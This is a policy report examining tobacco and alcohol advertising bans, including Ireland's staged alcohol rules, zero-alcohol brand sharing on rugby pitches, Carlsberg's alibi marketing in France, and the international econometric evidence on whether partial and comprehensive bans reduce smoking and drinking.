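A national ban is weaker if advertising can enter from another country. British law allows online tobacco advertising by someone who does no business in the UK and whose main market is elsewhere. An Indonesian website could therefore lawfully show a cigarette advertisement to someone in Cardiff. This exception probably matters little while the website is in Indonesian and sells to Indonesians, but it would matter more for a motor race or an English-language video with a worldwide audience.

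WHO's treaty guidelines recommend that countries ban both the advertising they send abroad and the advertising they receive. Additional guidelines on digital media describe companies paying influencers to post about their brands and coaching them on when to post and how to keep the posts from looking like staged advertisements. A company can also find an ordinary smoker's post and pay the platform to show it to more people. The original post may be legitimate personal expression, but paying to distribute it turns it into advertising. A rule based only on words and pictures would not distinguish the paid version from the original.

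The guidelines assign duties according to how much control each business has. Tobacco companies, advertising agencies and publishers should not produce or publish the advertising at all. Social networks should identify and remove it, at least once they have been told about it. Search engines and internet providers should disable access when they learn of it, but governments can require only reasonable efforts from them. This is sensible because an internet provider can't check every video, but an advertisement may reach many people before anyone reports it.

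### Can any ban be complete?

Companies could still use price to promote cigarettes even if a government banned every form of promotion on WHO's list. If a shop could show only a plain list of brands and prices, cutting the price of one brand by £1 would make the list promote that brand, although it contained only facts. The UK bans coupons and promotional discounts for cigarettes, but a company can still set a low ordinary price or pay retailers in ways that help them charge less. American companies already appear to spend much of their discount money on lowering shelf prices. Taxes and minimum prices are better suited to this problem than advertising law.

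New products are a more basic problem. The treaty's definition covers any method of promotion, but it applies only to tobacco. A nicotine pouch without tobacco falls outside it unless the advertising also promotes tobacco use. The new British law covers nicotine, but American companies have already sold vapes with chemicals that resemble nicotine. A pouch containing one of these might require another change to the law's definition.

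Governments can at least make such moves easier to see. The treaty requires countries without a comprehensive ban to make tobacco companies disclose what they spend on promotion that is still legal. WHO recommends disclosure under comprehensive bans too, because it could reveal a gap that officials had missed. Tobacco Control Laws' *Action Required for Advertising, Promotion and Sponsorship Not Banned* reports that Thailand requires manufacturers and importers to declare every year what they spend on marketing, advertising and sponsorship. If a company there reported a large marketing budget despite the ban, officials would have good reason to ask how the money was spent.

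## What did alcohol companies do when some advertising was closed to them?

In November 2021 Ireland banned alcohol advertising on the playing area at sports events. Guinness and Heineken logos still appeared on Irish rugby pitches that season, mostly in advertisements for alcohol-free versions of the beers. This kind of redirection can be easy to miss in spending records and surveys, because the brand stayed in the same place and only the advertised product changed. But Ireland's earlier restrictions on advertising on public transport and in cinemas seem to have reduced the number of people who noticed alcohol advertising in those places.

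### Ireland's staged restrictions

The Public Health (Alcohol) Act became law in October 2018, and successive governments have brought it into force in stages.

| Start | Restricted | Still lawful |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Public transport and its stops; outdoor advertising within 200 metres of a school or in council-run parks; most cinema advertising; alcohol branding on children's clothes | Most other billboards; advertising at pubs and breweries; cinema advertising with films rated 18 |
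| November 2020 | Alcohol advertising in ordinary shops | Advertising inside a separate alcohol area |
| November 2021 | The playing area during sports events; sponsorship of events that are for children or involve driving | Boards around the pitch; players' shirts; most other sponsorship |
| January 2025 | Television from 3 a.m. to 9 p.m.; weekday radio from 3 p.m. to 10 a.m. | Late-evening television; weekday radio while most children are at school |

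These are nearly all channel rules. The Act also contains a content rule that would limit alcohol advertisements to factual information, but it was still not in force in May 2026, according to *The sale and marketing of zero-alcohol drinks* (2026), a briefing from Alcohol Action Ireland, a charity that campaigns for tighter controls. Companies have had plenty of time to prepare for each stage. The broadcasting rule, for example, began more than six years after the Act became law, according to Lacourt's *Restrictions on alcohol advertising on radio and TV come into effect* (2025).

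### What Irish adults noticed

Critchlow and Moodie surveyed 1,007 adults in October 2019, the month before the first restrictions, and another 1,020 in October 2020. In 2019, 94.1 percent had noticed at least one of 13 kinds of alcohol marketing in the past month, and in 2020, 93.8 percent had.

The figure could hardly have fallen much even if the law had an effect, because the law restricted only three of the 13 kinds of marketing, and people were still counted if they noticed any one of the others. Critchlow and Moodie also estimated how often people saw marketing. Among those who answered every question, the median fell from 85 times a month to 74.

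The share of people who noticed marketing fell for nine of the 13 kinds, including advertising on public transport, on billboards and in cinemas. It didn't change significantly for streaming services, social media, special price offers or branded merchandise.

The pandemic could explain much of this pattern. About two-fifths fewer people were using public transport than before, and cinemas had closed or reduced their capacity. The odds of noticing sport and event sponsorship fell by 53 percent, compared with 34 percent for public transport advertising, even though the sponsorship rules hadn't started yet. Organisers had cancelled many events and limited the crowds at others. People could still see advertisements on streaming services and social media at home, which may be why awareness of those advertisements held up.

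### Separating the law from the lockdown

Northern Ireland had broadly similar pandemic measures but not the Irish advertising law. In *Have restrictions on alcohol advertising in Ireland affected awareness among adults?*, Critchlow, Moodie and colleagues compared surveys from both places in October 2020 and October 2021. If the pandemic alone had caused the fall in awareness of alcohol advertising in Ireland, awareness should have recovered in both places as life returned to normal.

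| Share of adults who noticed (percent) | Ireland 2019 | Ireland 2020 | Ireland 2021 | Northern Ireland 2020 | Northern Ireland 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport (banned) | 53.2 | 46.4 | 40.0 | 21.7 | 26.7 |
| Cinema (mostly banned) | 28.8 | 22.1 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 13.6 |
| Posters and billboards (partly banned) | 67.1 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 45.9 | 51.1 |
| Television | 79.4 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 56.1 | 62.6 |
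| Sport and event sponsorship | 76.1 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 46.6 | 47.5 |
| Streaming services | 40.0 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Social media | 48.1 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Branded merchandise | 63.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| Special price offers | 80.4 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 67.2 |

(These figures count "not sure" as a separate answer. Critchlow and Moodie's first paper left those answers out, so its percentages are higher.)

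Between 2020 and 2021, the share of people who noticed alcohol advertising on public transport fell by 6 percentage points in Ireland and rose by 5 points in Northern Ireland. Awareness of cinema advertising followed a similar pattern. Both differences were statistically significant, and the law is the most likely explanation.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Critchlow and colleagues had no money for a Northern Irish survey in 2019, so both surveys they compared came after the Irish ban. The surveys can show that awareness recovered in one place and not the other, but not how much the law initially reduced it. The two places also differed from the start. In 2020 Irish adults were about twice as likely as Northern Irish adults to notice alcohol advertising on public transport, even though Ireland had banned it.

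The evidence on billboards is weaker. Irish awareness stayed at about 60 percent in 2021 while Northern Irish awareness rose by 5 points, but this difference was not significant. The law didn't restrict most billboards, so a small effect would be unsurprising. The share of people who recalled outdoor alcohol advertising fell from 67 percent before the Act to 60 percent after it, although the survey can't show that the law caused the fall. Alcohol Action Ireland incorrectly cites the survey as showing that people were as likely to recall this advertising after the Act as before it.

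### Did the advertising move to other channels?

If companies had moved their bus and cinema advertising to social media, we would expect the share of people who noticed alcohol advertising on social media to rise more in Ireland than in Northern Ireland. Between 2020 and 2021 it rose by 1 percentage point in Ireland and fell by 3 points in Northern Ireland, but this difference could easily be chance. Critchlow and colleagues compared how the odds of noticing no advertising changed in each of the ten unrestricted channels, and found no significant difference between the two places in any of them.

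This is only weak evidence against redirection. Companies could have moved their money in the first year of the ban, before the Northern Irish surveys began. They could also have moved it to television or sponsorship that people see on both sides of the border, which would have raised awareness in both places. Critchlow and colleagues think the changing pandemic measures make it impossible to identify redirection from these surveys, and suggest using data on advertising spending instead.

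Special price offers were the most widely noticed kind of marketing in 2021, and awareness of them had barely changed since 2019. In September 2026 the health minister banned shops from offering one form of them, loyalty-card prices on alcohol (Michael, 2026, *Health minister bans retailers from offering loyalty card prices on alcohol products*). Some shops had been showing two prices for the same drink.

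### Beer brands on the rugby pitch

Two years after Ireland banned alcohol advertising on public transport, 40 percent of adults still said they had noticed it there in the past month. Some may have seen advertisements for zero-alcohol beers, which companies were running on public transport under the same brand names as their ordinary beers. Others had probably misremembered, or were thinking of a pub sign near a bus stop.

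Rugby provides better evidence of this brand sharing. *Alcohol branding during rugby union matches in Ireland* (Critchlow and Purves, 2023) examined YouTube highlights of 14 matches played in Ireland between December 2021 and May 2022, after the country banned alcohol advertising on the playing area. Heineken sponsored the European Rugby Champions Cup and Guinness sponsored the Six Nations Championship.

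| Brand appearances on the playing area | Champions Cup (11 matches) | Six Nations (3 matches) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-alcohol version | 324 | 51 | 375 |
| Brand logo with no mention of zero alcohol | 96 | 10 | 106 |
| Total | 420 | 61 | 481 |

The zero-alcohol branding was mostly on the protective pads around the goalposts. The Guinness pads showed the brand name and gold harp on a black background, much like ordinary Guinness branding, with "0.0" in blue. Heineken 0.0 kept the red star and brand name but used a blue background instead of Heineken's usual green.

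The other 106 appearances were mostly on flags and flagpoles at the edge of the pitch. These showed Guinness's harp, or a tournament logo with Heineken's red star in the middle. Critchlow and Purves classify them as alibi marketing for ordinary beer, because none of them mentioned a zero-alcohol product. The law may not cover all of them, since it is unclear whether the flags count as part of the playing area.

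A brand appeared on average once every 8 to 19 seconds, depending on the match. Critchlow and Purves counted the same goalpost pad again whenever the camera angle changed, so the 481 appearances were not all separate advertisements, and a typical one lasted three seconds. Highlights also concentrate on scoring, which tends to happen near the goalposts, so a full broadcast would probably show the pads less often. But the count left out players' shirts and the boards around the pitch, where companies could still advertise ordinary beer.

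The study shows that the two sponsors kept their brands on the pitch, but it can't show how much branding the rule removed because it has no count from before the ban. Some of this branding was still there after the daytime broadcasting ban began. During the 2025 Six Nations match against England, the Guinness logo appeared in the centre of the pitch with "0.0" attached.

Companies have responded in a similar way to the rule that shops must keep alcohol in a separate area. Alcohol Action Ireland describes "zero zones", where shops display zero-alcohol versions of beer and spirits brands outside that area.

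### Is zero-alcohol advertising a loophole?

Irish law defines alcohol as a drink with more than 0.5 percent alcohol by volume. The Irish Times' *Advertising zero-alcohol drinks ‘flagrant breach’ of laws, campaign group claims* reports that the Health Service Executive, which enforces the advertising rules, therefore considers zero-alcohol products outside the definition. Campaigners point out that the law also covers indirect advertising of alcohol, including through trademarks and logos. On their reading, an advertisement for Guinness 0.0 can also be an unlawful advertisement for Guinness.

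The campaigners' main argument is that zero-alcohol advertising sells ordinary alcohol. The team behind Heineken 0.0's Irish campaign wrote in an entry for a 2021 marketing award that the campaign had a "beneficial effect on Heineken main brand". Diageo, which makes Guinness, has reported that its Six Nations sponsorship increased stadium sales of both Guinness and Guinness 0.0, with much larger volumes of the ordinary version.

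These statements are useful because they come from the companies, but award entries are meant to impress judges. The stadium sales are also hard to interpret, because the sponsorship promoted ordinary Guinness too. Neither statement gives an estimate of how much ordinary beer the zero-alcohol advertising sold.

Alcohol Action Ireland also reports that zero-alcohol products received 25 percent of outdoor advertising spending on alcohol brands in 2022, but made up only a little over 1 percent of the alcohol market. We would expect this if companies were using these products to keep their main brands visible. But new products often need a lot of advertising before they sell much, so companies might have spent heavily on them even without the restrictions.

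A clearer case is a Katie Taylor fight in May 2023, where the boxing ring carried advertising for Forged Irish Stout 0.0, which nobody could buy. The manufacturer said it was in development, but it still wasn't on sale three years later. The advertisement could hardly have sold any zero-alcohol stout that night, but it could remind viewers of the ordinary stout.

Research on young people gives campaigners some further support. Alcohol Action Ireland cites focus groups in which children rarely recognised zero-alcohol sports sponsorship as marketing for an alcohol-free product. One child remembered only "the alcohol brand". The group also cites an Australian reaction-time experiment which found that zero-alcohol products prompt teenagers to think of alcohol. These studies suggest that the shared branding reminds young people of alcohol, but they don't show that it leads them to drink more.

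Producers reply that they are advertising a lawful product that contains no alcohol. Cormac Healy, director of the trade body Drinks Ireland, told The Irish Times that it was "patently misguided and nonsensical" to think restricting advertisements for non-alcoholic drinks would reduce alcohol consumption. He argued that campaigners misrepresent how people use these products and who benefits from them. He also denied that the industry targets children and said its advertising follows guidelines that limit it to adult audiences.

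The reply is most convincing if drinkers choose zero-alcohol beer instead of ordinary beer. A regular Heineken drinker may be more willing to try an alcohol-free beer with a familiar name, so brand sharing could help some people drink less. But companies have also told investors and the trade press that they want zero-alcohol beer to compete with other drinks. A director at Heineken UK named Coke, Fanta, tea and coffee as competitors. If someone chooses Heineken 0.0 instead of Coke, the company gains a sale but that person drinks no less alcohol. Alcohol Action Ireland cites early British research that found no real evidence of people replacing alcohol with these drinks.

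Both sides could be partly right. A zero-alcohol advertisement might lead some adults to drink less while making teenagers more familiar with a beer brand. The size of each effect matters more for policy than whether the advertised drink contains alcohol.

The promise to advertise only to adults also allows some children in the audience. According to Ibec, the business group that includes Drinks Ireland, Irish codes allow alcohol advertising in any medium whose audience is at least 75 percent adult. Children make up a little under a quarter of Ireland's population, so a rugby match watched by a cross-section of the country would qualify.

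### France limits what advertisements may say

France's Loi Évin of 1991 bans television advertising and sports sponsorship for drinks above 1.2 percent alcohol, and has an unusually strict rule on the content of the advertising it allows. Public Health Scotland's *Rapid review of evidence about alcohol marketing and advertising* (2025) describes the law's approach as setting out what advertisers can or must do, instead of listing what they can't. They can give facts such as a drink's strength, origin, ingredients and method of production, and must include a health warning. A poster can therefore describe how a beer is brewed but can't show friends enjoying it at a party.

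Parliament has loosened the law several times. It allowed alcohol posters throughout the country in 1994 and most online advertising in 2009. In 2016 it decided that material about wine regions and France's culinary heritage would not count as alcohol advertising, so a region could promote its wines without following the law's content rule.

When France hosted the Euro 2016 football tournament, Carlsberg was an official sponsor, but its name didn't appear on the digital boards around the pitch. The boards instead showed "Probably" and "the best in the world", two phrases from its long-running slogan "Probably the best lager in the world", in Carlsberg's usual lettering on a green background. Murray, Opazo Breton and colleagues (2018), in *Carlsberg alibi marketing in the UEFA euro 2016 football finals*, counted 746 appearances of these phrases in British broadcasts of the last seven matches.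 At least one of them was visible for 8.6 percent of playing time.

Murray and colleagues argue that this appears to break French law, because Carlsberg had registered "Probably" as a trademark in 2010. Carlsberg defended its marketing. The researchers also cite an estimate that half of people recalled the advertising when prompted, a good result for a sponsor that couldn't use its name. But like Ferrari's barcode, the slogan probably worked best on people who already knew the brand, and Carlsberg had sponsored football since at least 1988.

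The phrases were visible for only 1.8 percent of playing time in the match between France and Iceland. Iceland also bans alcohol advertising, so Carlsberg may have reduced its advertising to comply with Icelandic law. One match is little evidence, but if this is the explanation, Iceland's ban affected what spectators saw in France.

The French rule on what alcohol advertisements can say wouldn't have settled the dispute. "Probably" would be unlawful in an alcohol advertisement because it isn't a fact about a beer's strength or ingredients. But a company can argue that the word isn't an alcohol advertisement, just as brewers in Ireland can argue that a Guinness 0.0 logo advertises only the alcohol-free beer. Someone has to decide what counts as an alcohol advertisement before applying either a restriction on places or a restriction on wording.

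When the product is obvious, the content rule has the advantage of also covering packaging. In 2016 Carlsberg had to withdraw some of its packaging from sale in France because it broke the Loi Évin. Ireland's rules on advertising on buses and sports pitches would not have affected the design of Carlsberg's packs.

### Thailand, India and Norway

Companies have used shared branding on water as well as on alcohol-free beer. Since 2008 Thai law has banned people from showing an alcoholic drink's name or trademark in ways that encourage drinking. But Thai brewers sell soda water and drinking water under beer brands such as Singha and Chang, and can advertise these products with similar logos. Focus groups with young Thais suggested that this shared branding made them more familiar with the alcohol brands. Focus groups can't show how common this effect was or whether it led to more drinking.

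India's restrictions make it almost impossible to advertise whisky directly, so Diageo promoted a lemonade with full Johnnie Walker branding at the Lollapalooza India music festival. A rule covering only low-alcohol and alcohol-free versions of alcoholic drinks would not apply to the lemonade or the water.

Norway's rule is broader. It has banned nearly all alcohol advertising to consumers since 1975, and it extended the ban to other products that carry the same brand or distinctive mark as an alcoholic drink. Critchlow and colleagues say this avoids the situation in Ireland. The ban would cover Guinness 0.0, Singha water and Johnnie Walker lemonade if companies advertised them in Norway.

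A Norwegian brewer can still sell an alcohol-free beer under its usual brand, but it needs a separate brand to advertise it. Under the same rule, Irish producers could still promote alcohol-free beer to people who want to drink less, which answers part of their argument. But launching a new brand costs money, and drinkers may be less willing to try it. The rule could therefore reduce sales of alcohol-free beer as well as removing reminders of ordinary beer.

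Companies could still give an alcohol-free beer a new name but similar colours or lettering, and regulators would have to decide whether these count as a distinctive mark. They could also reach Norwegians through foreign websites and sports broadcasts. There is much less evidence on how often companies do either than on brand sharing in Ireland.

### Finland restricts social-media techniques

Since 2015 Finland has restricted how alcohol companies use social media, without banning them from it. They can't promote alcohol through games, lotteries or contests. They also can't use consumer-made pictures or text in their marketing, or publish material intended for consumers to share.

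The Finnish law forbids a brewer from offering a prize for the best photograph people post of themselves with its beer. Such a contest could reach thousands of people for the cost of the prize, because each entrant shows the beer to their friends. The brewer can still pay a platform to show people an ordinary beer advertisement.

If brewers replaced contests with paid advertisements, their recorded spending on social media might rise even if their advertising became less persuasive. Contests cost little and appear in few spending figures, and people may trust a friend's photograph more than an advertisement. Awareness surveys could also miss the change, because someone who noticed a friend's post one year and a paid advertisement the next would give the same answer both times.

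Brewers could also pay influencers to post about beer, or let consumers share ordinary advertisements unprompted. A regulator may struggle to prove that a company intended people to share a funny video, since people share all kinds of things.

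## Do partial bans reduce smoking and drinking?

Several international comparisons suggest that broad tobacco advertising bans reduce smoking by a few percent. There is only weak evidence for the claim, often made by campaigners and governments, that partial bans do nothing. Most studies of partial bans are too imprecise to tell a small effect from none, and one found a large effect in poorer countries. There is much less research on alcohol, and two reviews published within a month of each other in 2025 disagree about whether it shows anything.

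### How researchers score bans

Economists estimate the effect of a ban using data from many countries over many years on cigarettes smoked per adult, cigarette prices, incomes and advertising laws. Their models usually give each country its own baseline, to account for lasting differences such as culture, and adjust for changes that affect every country in a given year. The estimated effect is how much smoking changed after a country changed its law, compared with countries that kept theirs.

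*The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries* (Blecher, 2008) describes Saffer and Chaloupka's system for scoring countries by how many of seven media they ban advertising in: television, radio, print, outdoor advertising, cinema, shops and sponsorship. A country's policy is weak if it covers up to two of these, limited if it covers three or four, and comprehensive if it covers five or more.

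This is a much lower standard than the tobacco treaty's. A country could allow shop advertising and sponsorship and still count as having a comprehensive ban, although its ban would be partial. Even a country that banned advertising in all seven media could allow price promotions and branded clothing. So if these studies show that "comprehensive" bans work, they also show that some broad partial bans work.

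### Two estimates that don't quite agree

Saffer and Chaloupka studied 22 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, using data from 1970 to 1992. They found that comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3 percent and that limited bans had little or no effect. Blecher later scored bans the same way in 51 countries, 30 of them developing, using data from 1990 onwards.

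| Change in tobacco consumption (percent) | Limited ban | Comprehensive ban |
|---|---|---|
| Saffer and Chaloupka, 22 OECD countries | Little or none | −6.3 |
| Blecher, all countries | −2.6 (not significant) | −6.7 |
| Blecher, developing countries | −13.6 | −23.5 |

(Blecher reads the percentages straight off a logarithmic model. Exact conversions for the developing countries would be about 13 and 21 percent.)

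If the estimate for limited bans in developing countries is right, partial bans can reduce smoking. Blecher suggests that smokers in poorer countries respond more to any policy, partly because they know less about the health risks. Companies there might also have fewer other media worth moving their advertising to.

The results for all 51 countries don't establish that comprehensive bans work better than limited ones either, because the ranges of possible effects overlap too much. Within Blecher's margins of error, a limited ban could have done anything from reducing consumption by 9 percent to raising it by 5 percent, and a comprehensive ban anything from reducing it by 13 percent to having roughly no effect.

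However, the estimate for limited bans in developing countries is fragile. Only one of the 30 countries had a limited ban in 1990 and none did in 2005, because countries usually passed through this stage on the way to a broader ban. The estimate therefore depends on a few countries over a few years. It also depends on where Blecher draws the line between the categories:

| Bans needed for limited / comprehensive | Limited ban, developing countries | Comprehensive ban, developing countries |
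|---|---|---|
| 3–4 / 5–7 (main analysis) | −13.6 | −23.5 |
| 2–3 / 4–7 | −1.7 (not significant) | −20.8 |
| 4–5 / 6–7 | +20.3 | +2.9 (not significant) |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Countries with four or more bans smoked about a fifth less than others in one version, and as much or more in the other. There may be a misprint, since another figure in these tables has the opposite sign to its test statistic.

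Saffer and Chaloupka's result is fragile too. According to Blecher, their first analysis of the whole period linked comprehensive bans to slightly higher consumption in all four of their data sets, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. The reduction appeared when they dropped the years before 1984. They explain that they did this because few countries had changed their laws by then. This is reasonable, but a result is less convincing when it depends on a start date chosen after the first analysis.

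Blecher also tried a model in which this year's smoking depends partly on last year's, because smoking is addictive. Neither kind of ban had a significant effect across all countries, and comprehensive bans had only a very small one in developing countries. But these estimates cover only the first year, and the effects accumulate over later years. If 90 percent of any change carried over to the next year, an initial fall of 1 percent would eventually become a fall of about 10 percent. In developing countries the carry-over was close to 100 percent, which makes the long-run effect almost impossible to estimate reliably.

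### Studies that found no effect

The economist Jon Nelson has repeatedly found that advertising bans don't work. *Youth Smoking Prevalence in Developed and Developing Countries* (Nelson, 2003) used surveys of school pupils in 24 developed and 42 developing countries, and found that neither partial nor complete bans had much effect on how many pupils smoked. But the study compared countries at roughly one point in time, so it couldn't measure how smoking changed after a ban. Nelson disclosed that he had consulted for a law firm that represents the tobacco industry.

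Nelson also studied adults in 20 OECD countries from 1970 to 1995 and again found no significant effect. Blecher criticises that study for not adjusting for changes that affected every country, and points out that its final estimates showed small but statistically insignificant reductions.

Another study, by the consultant Michael Stewart, found that smoking was 3.8 percent higher in countries with bans. One suggested explanation is that the bans also removed the health warnings in tobacco advertisements. Blecher doubts this, because warnings on packs were becoming more common. Stewart had worked for a confederation of European cigarette manufacturers, though Blecher doesn't know whether it paid for this research.

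Lancaster and Lancaster counted the significance tests in published studies and concluded that full or partial bans probably have "little or no effect" on total demand, as quoted by Franke and Andrews in *comment on 'the economics of tobacco advertising'*. This method gives a study with ten estimates ten times the weight of a study with one. It also treats an insignificant reduction as zero, although many small reductions in the same direction are some evidence of a real effect.

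*Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 24 studies, counting each once. Eighteen found that a ban reduced tobacco consumption, but only ten of those reductions were statistically significant. Three studies found an insignificant increase, and three gave no clear direction. If bans had no effect, we would expect about as many increases as reductions. But 15 of the studies examined the same American broadcast ban with overlapping data, so their results aren't independent.

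Those 15 studies are also the largest body of evidence on a single partial ban. Five found a statistically significant reduction in smoking, seven an insignificant reduction and two an insignificant increase, while one didn't report a direction. One study estimated that by 1992 Americans were smoking 3 to 4 percent less than they would have without the ban. Another estimated a 4.9 percent increase, which was not significant.

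Some of the reductions may have a different cause. Quentin and colleagues explain that manufacturers had been putting less tobacco in each cigarette since the mid-1950s, and that smokers may have bought more cigarettes to compensate. If that growth in purchases was ending around 1970 anyway, the slowdown would look like an effect of the ban in a simple before-and-after model.

### Does advertising only move smokers between brands?

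Tobacco companies argue that advertising only affects which brands existing smokers choose, so banning it can't reduce total smoking. Some evidence supports this. Blecher lists 35 studies of advertising spending and tobacco consumption, of which 18 found no significant effect and 17 found that advertising increased consumption.

The usual reply is that these studies examine small changes in spending when companies already advertise heavily. Because returns diminish, a little more advertising may do almost nothing at that point, but removing most of it could still have a large effect. Quentin and colleagues report that some researchers therefore reject this method for judging comprehensive bans.

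Advertising can also increase the number of smokers even when most of each company's new customers come from rivals. Suppose two cigarette companies each gain 100 customers from a campaign, 95 from the other company and five who would otherwise not have smoked. The switching cancels out and leaves ten more smokers, although a marketing director at either company could truthfully say that 95 percent of the gains came from a rival.

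The drinks industry's own evidence supports this reply. Public Health Scotland describes a review of 40 publications that British advertising trade bodies issued between 1981 and 2016. The publications contained good evidence that advertising affects brand choice, as the industry says, but they also described campaigns that had increased total consumption by recruiting new drinkers and creating new occasions to drink. Trade bodies want advertising to look effective, so they may have selected the most successful campaigns. Public Health Scotland also mentions a study in which advertising affected which brands teenagers chose but not necessarily how much they drank.

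### A larger analysis of tobacco bans

*Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 16 newer studies with about half a million participants in total. Where bans were in force, the odds of being a smoker were 20 percent lower and the risk of starting was 37 percent lower. Bans had no clear link with quitting.

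If a quarter of adults smoked before, 20 percent lower odds of smoking would reduce the share to about 21 percent, a fall of roughly one-sixth rather than one-fifth. It is plausible that advertising bans reduce starting without increasing quitting, since they may protect people who don't yet smoke more than they help people who are addicted. In a separate meta-analysis, *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions*, Akter, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that anti-smoking campaigns, health warnings and taxes were the most effective policies for helping people quit.

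Most of the studies that Saad and colleagues included assessed only partial bans, according to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal. The reductions, if real, are therefore further evidence that partial bans can work. Saad and colleagues infer that comprehensive bans would probably do more. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decreases Tobacco Use* (2026) wrongly presents the 20 and 37 percent figures as results for comprehensive bans.

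The bans probably did not cause all of the reduction. Most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias. Their results also differed far more than chance would explain, so the 20 percent average is a poor forecast of any particular law's effect.

Earlier reviews were less positive. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* (2015) examined four reviews of advertising bans, including the one by Quentin and colleagues, and reported that none had found a clear reduction in smoking. Policy models can make the evidence look more settled than it is. For example, *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries* (2021) assumes that a partial ban reduces smoking by 1 percent and a comprehensive ban by 9 percent, so its forecasts necessarily favour comprehensive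 bans.

### Alcohol

Saffer and Dave (2002), in *Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol Advertising Bans*, studied 20 OECD countries from 1970 to 1995 and estimated that one more advertising ban could reduce drinking by 5 to 8 percent. This estimate supports partial bans. The IEA, a British free-market think tank, wrongly describes 8 percent as the effect of banning all alcohol advertising.

Saffer and Dave counted bans in three media. They gave no points for limits on broadcasting times or on what advertisements say, because they thought advertisers were good at evading them. Ireland's daytime broadcasting ban would score zero, so the study can't show whether such rules work.

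Nelson (2010), in *Alcohol advertising bans, consumption and control policies in seventeen OECD countries, 1975-2000*, controlled for ageing populations and other alcohol policies, which earlier studies had left out, and concluded that advertising bans "do not reduce alcohol demand". The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, cites a different result from what appears to be the same study. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies* (Gapstur, Mariosa and colleagues, 2025) reports that broadcast bans in the 17 countries were associated with 3.8 percent lower consumption, a statistically significant difference. Presumably the figure comes from one of several models, and Nelson gave more weight to the others.

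The best evidence on a single country comes from Norway's 1975 ban on alcohol advertising. Rossow (2021) analysed recorded alcohol sales from 1960 to 2006, adjusting for prices and wages, and found an immediate and lasting reduction of about 7 percent. Few studies follow a ban for so long. But the study had no control country, so another change in Norway around 1975 could explain the fall. Recorded sales also omit home-made alcohol and purchases abroad.

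IARC's working group concluded that there is "sufficient evidence" that strong marketing bans reduce drinking. It counts a ban as "strong" if it covers all alcoholic drinks in at least one major type of media (print, broadcast or outdoor). Many of these would be partial bans, and the group found no informative study of a total ban.

It relied on four studies: the Norwegian one, the two international comparisons, and one of a Canadian province that banned alcohol marketing for 14 months in 1971–72. Drinking there didn't change significantly, while it rose significantly in a similar province without a ban. This suggests that the ban may have limited drinking, but it doesn't show that the difference between the two provinces was itself significant. Saffer and Dave also note that Canadian provinces receive a lot of American television, so residents may have kept seeing alcohol advertisements.

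A month before IARC published its conclusion, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (Guindon, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 reviews of policies on alcohol sales and marketing. Unlike IARC, Guindon and colleagues found too little evidence on marketing rules to draw any conclusion. They did find consistent evidence that making alcohol harder to buy reduces drinking.

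Public Health Scotland considers restrictions on alcohol marketing effective on balance, but finds mixed evidence on whether comprehensive bans work better than partial ones. It describes a review covering 45 places, in which most studies found no significant effect. It also describes a study of Poland and the Baltic states, where consumption responded to rules on price and availability but not detectably to marketing restrictions. Both groups of researchers suggest that advertising restrictions may take longer to work.

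The reviews seem to disagree mainly about how much to infer from a few old and imperfect studies. Almost all the data also predate online alcohol advertising.

### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of a ban

Governments usually combine advertising bans with other policies. Finland banned tobacco advertising completely in 1977, and a later study estimated that smoking was 7 percent lower as a result. But Finland introduced other tobacco rules at the same time, and Quentin and colleagues warn that the study can't separate their effects from the ban's. Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) found in *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* that smoking bans, health warnings, advertising bans and taxes have larger effects when countries adopt them together. If so, the effect of an advertising ban may differ between countries, depending on their other policies.

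Attitudes may also change before the law does. Nelson argues that governments ban tobacco advertising once smoking has fallen so far that smokers have little political influence. This could mislead a study. Suppose smoking falls by 2 percent a year in one country and by 1 percent a year elsewhere. The first country bans advertising after five years, and the ban has no effect. Average smoking there is still about 10 percent lower in the five years after the ban than in the five years before it, compared with about 5 percent lower elsewhere. The ban therefore appears to have reduced smoking by about 5 percent, nearly as much as Saffer and Chaloupka's estimate for comprehensive bans. Adjusting for each country's baseline and for each year doesn't solve the problem, because smoking was already falling faster in the first country.

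For alcohol, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Saffer and Dave found that governments become less likely to add bans when drinking falls. If bans tend to follow heavy drinking, simply comparing countries with and without bans will underestimate the effect of bans. They tried to correct for this by modelling drinking and the adoption of bans together, but such corrections depend on finding something that affects the law without directly affecting drinking.

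Scores also reflect the law as written rather than how well it is enforced, and smokers in China often noticed television advertising that was already illegal. A study that scores unenforced bans as highly as enforced ones will tend to underestimate the effect of enforced bans. It will also count a cinema ban the same as a television ban, even if companies had spent ten times as much on television.

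Another problem is that most studies assume a ban has its full effect at once. If advertising mainly affects whether teenagers start smoking, total consumption would change slowly as those teenagers replaced older smokers. Saad and colleagues did find a larger reduction in smoking in studies covering five to ten years than in shorter ones. But longer studies also have to account for more taxes and campaigns.

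### How confident can we be?

Broad tobacco advertising bans probably reduce smoking. Most of the evidence from comparisons of countries, long-running national statistics and surveys of individuals supports this. For rich countries, a reduction of a few percent seems the most reasonable estimate. Blecher's estimate of 23.5 percent for developing countries depends too heavily on how the bans are scored to use as a forecast.

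Some partial bans on tobacco advertising probably reduce smoking slightly, and a ban covering most major media could do more. Comprehensive bans are likely to work better because they leave companies fewer other ways to promote their products, but this argument is mostly theoretical, and comparisons between countries are too imprecise to confirm it.

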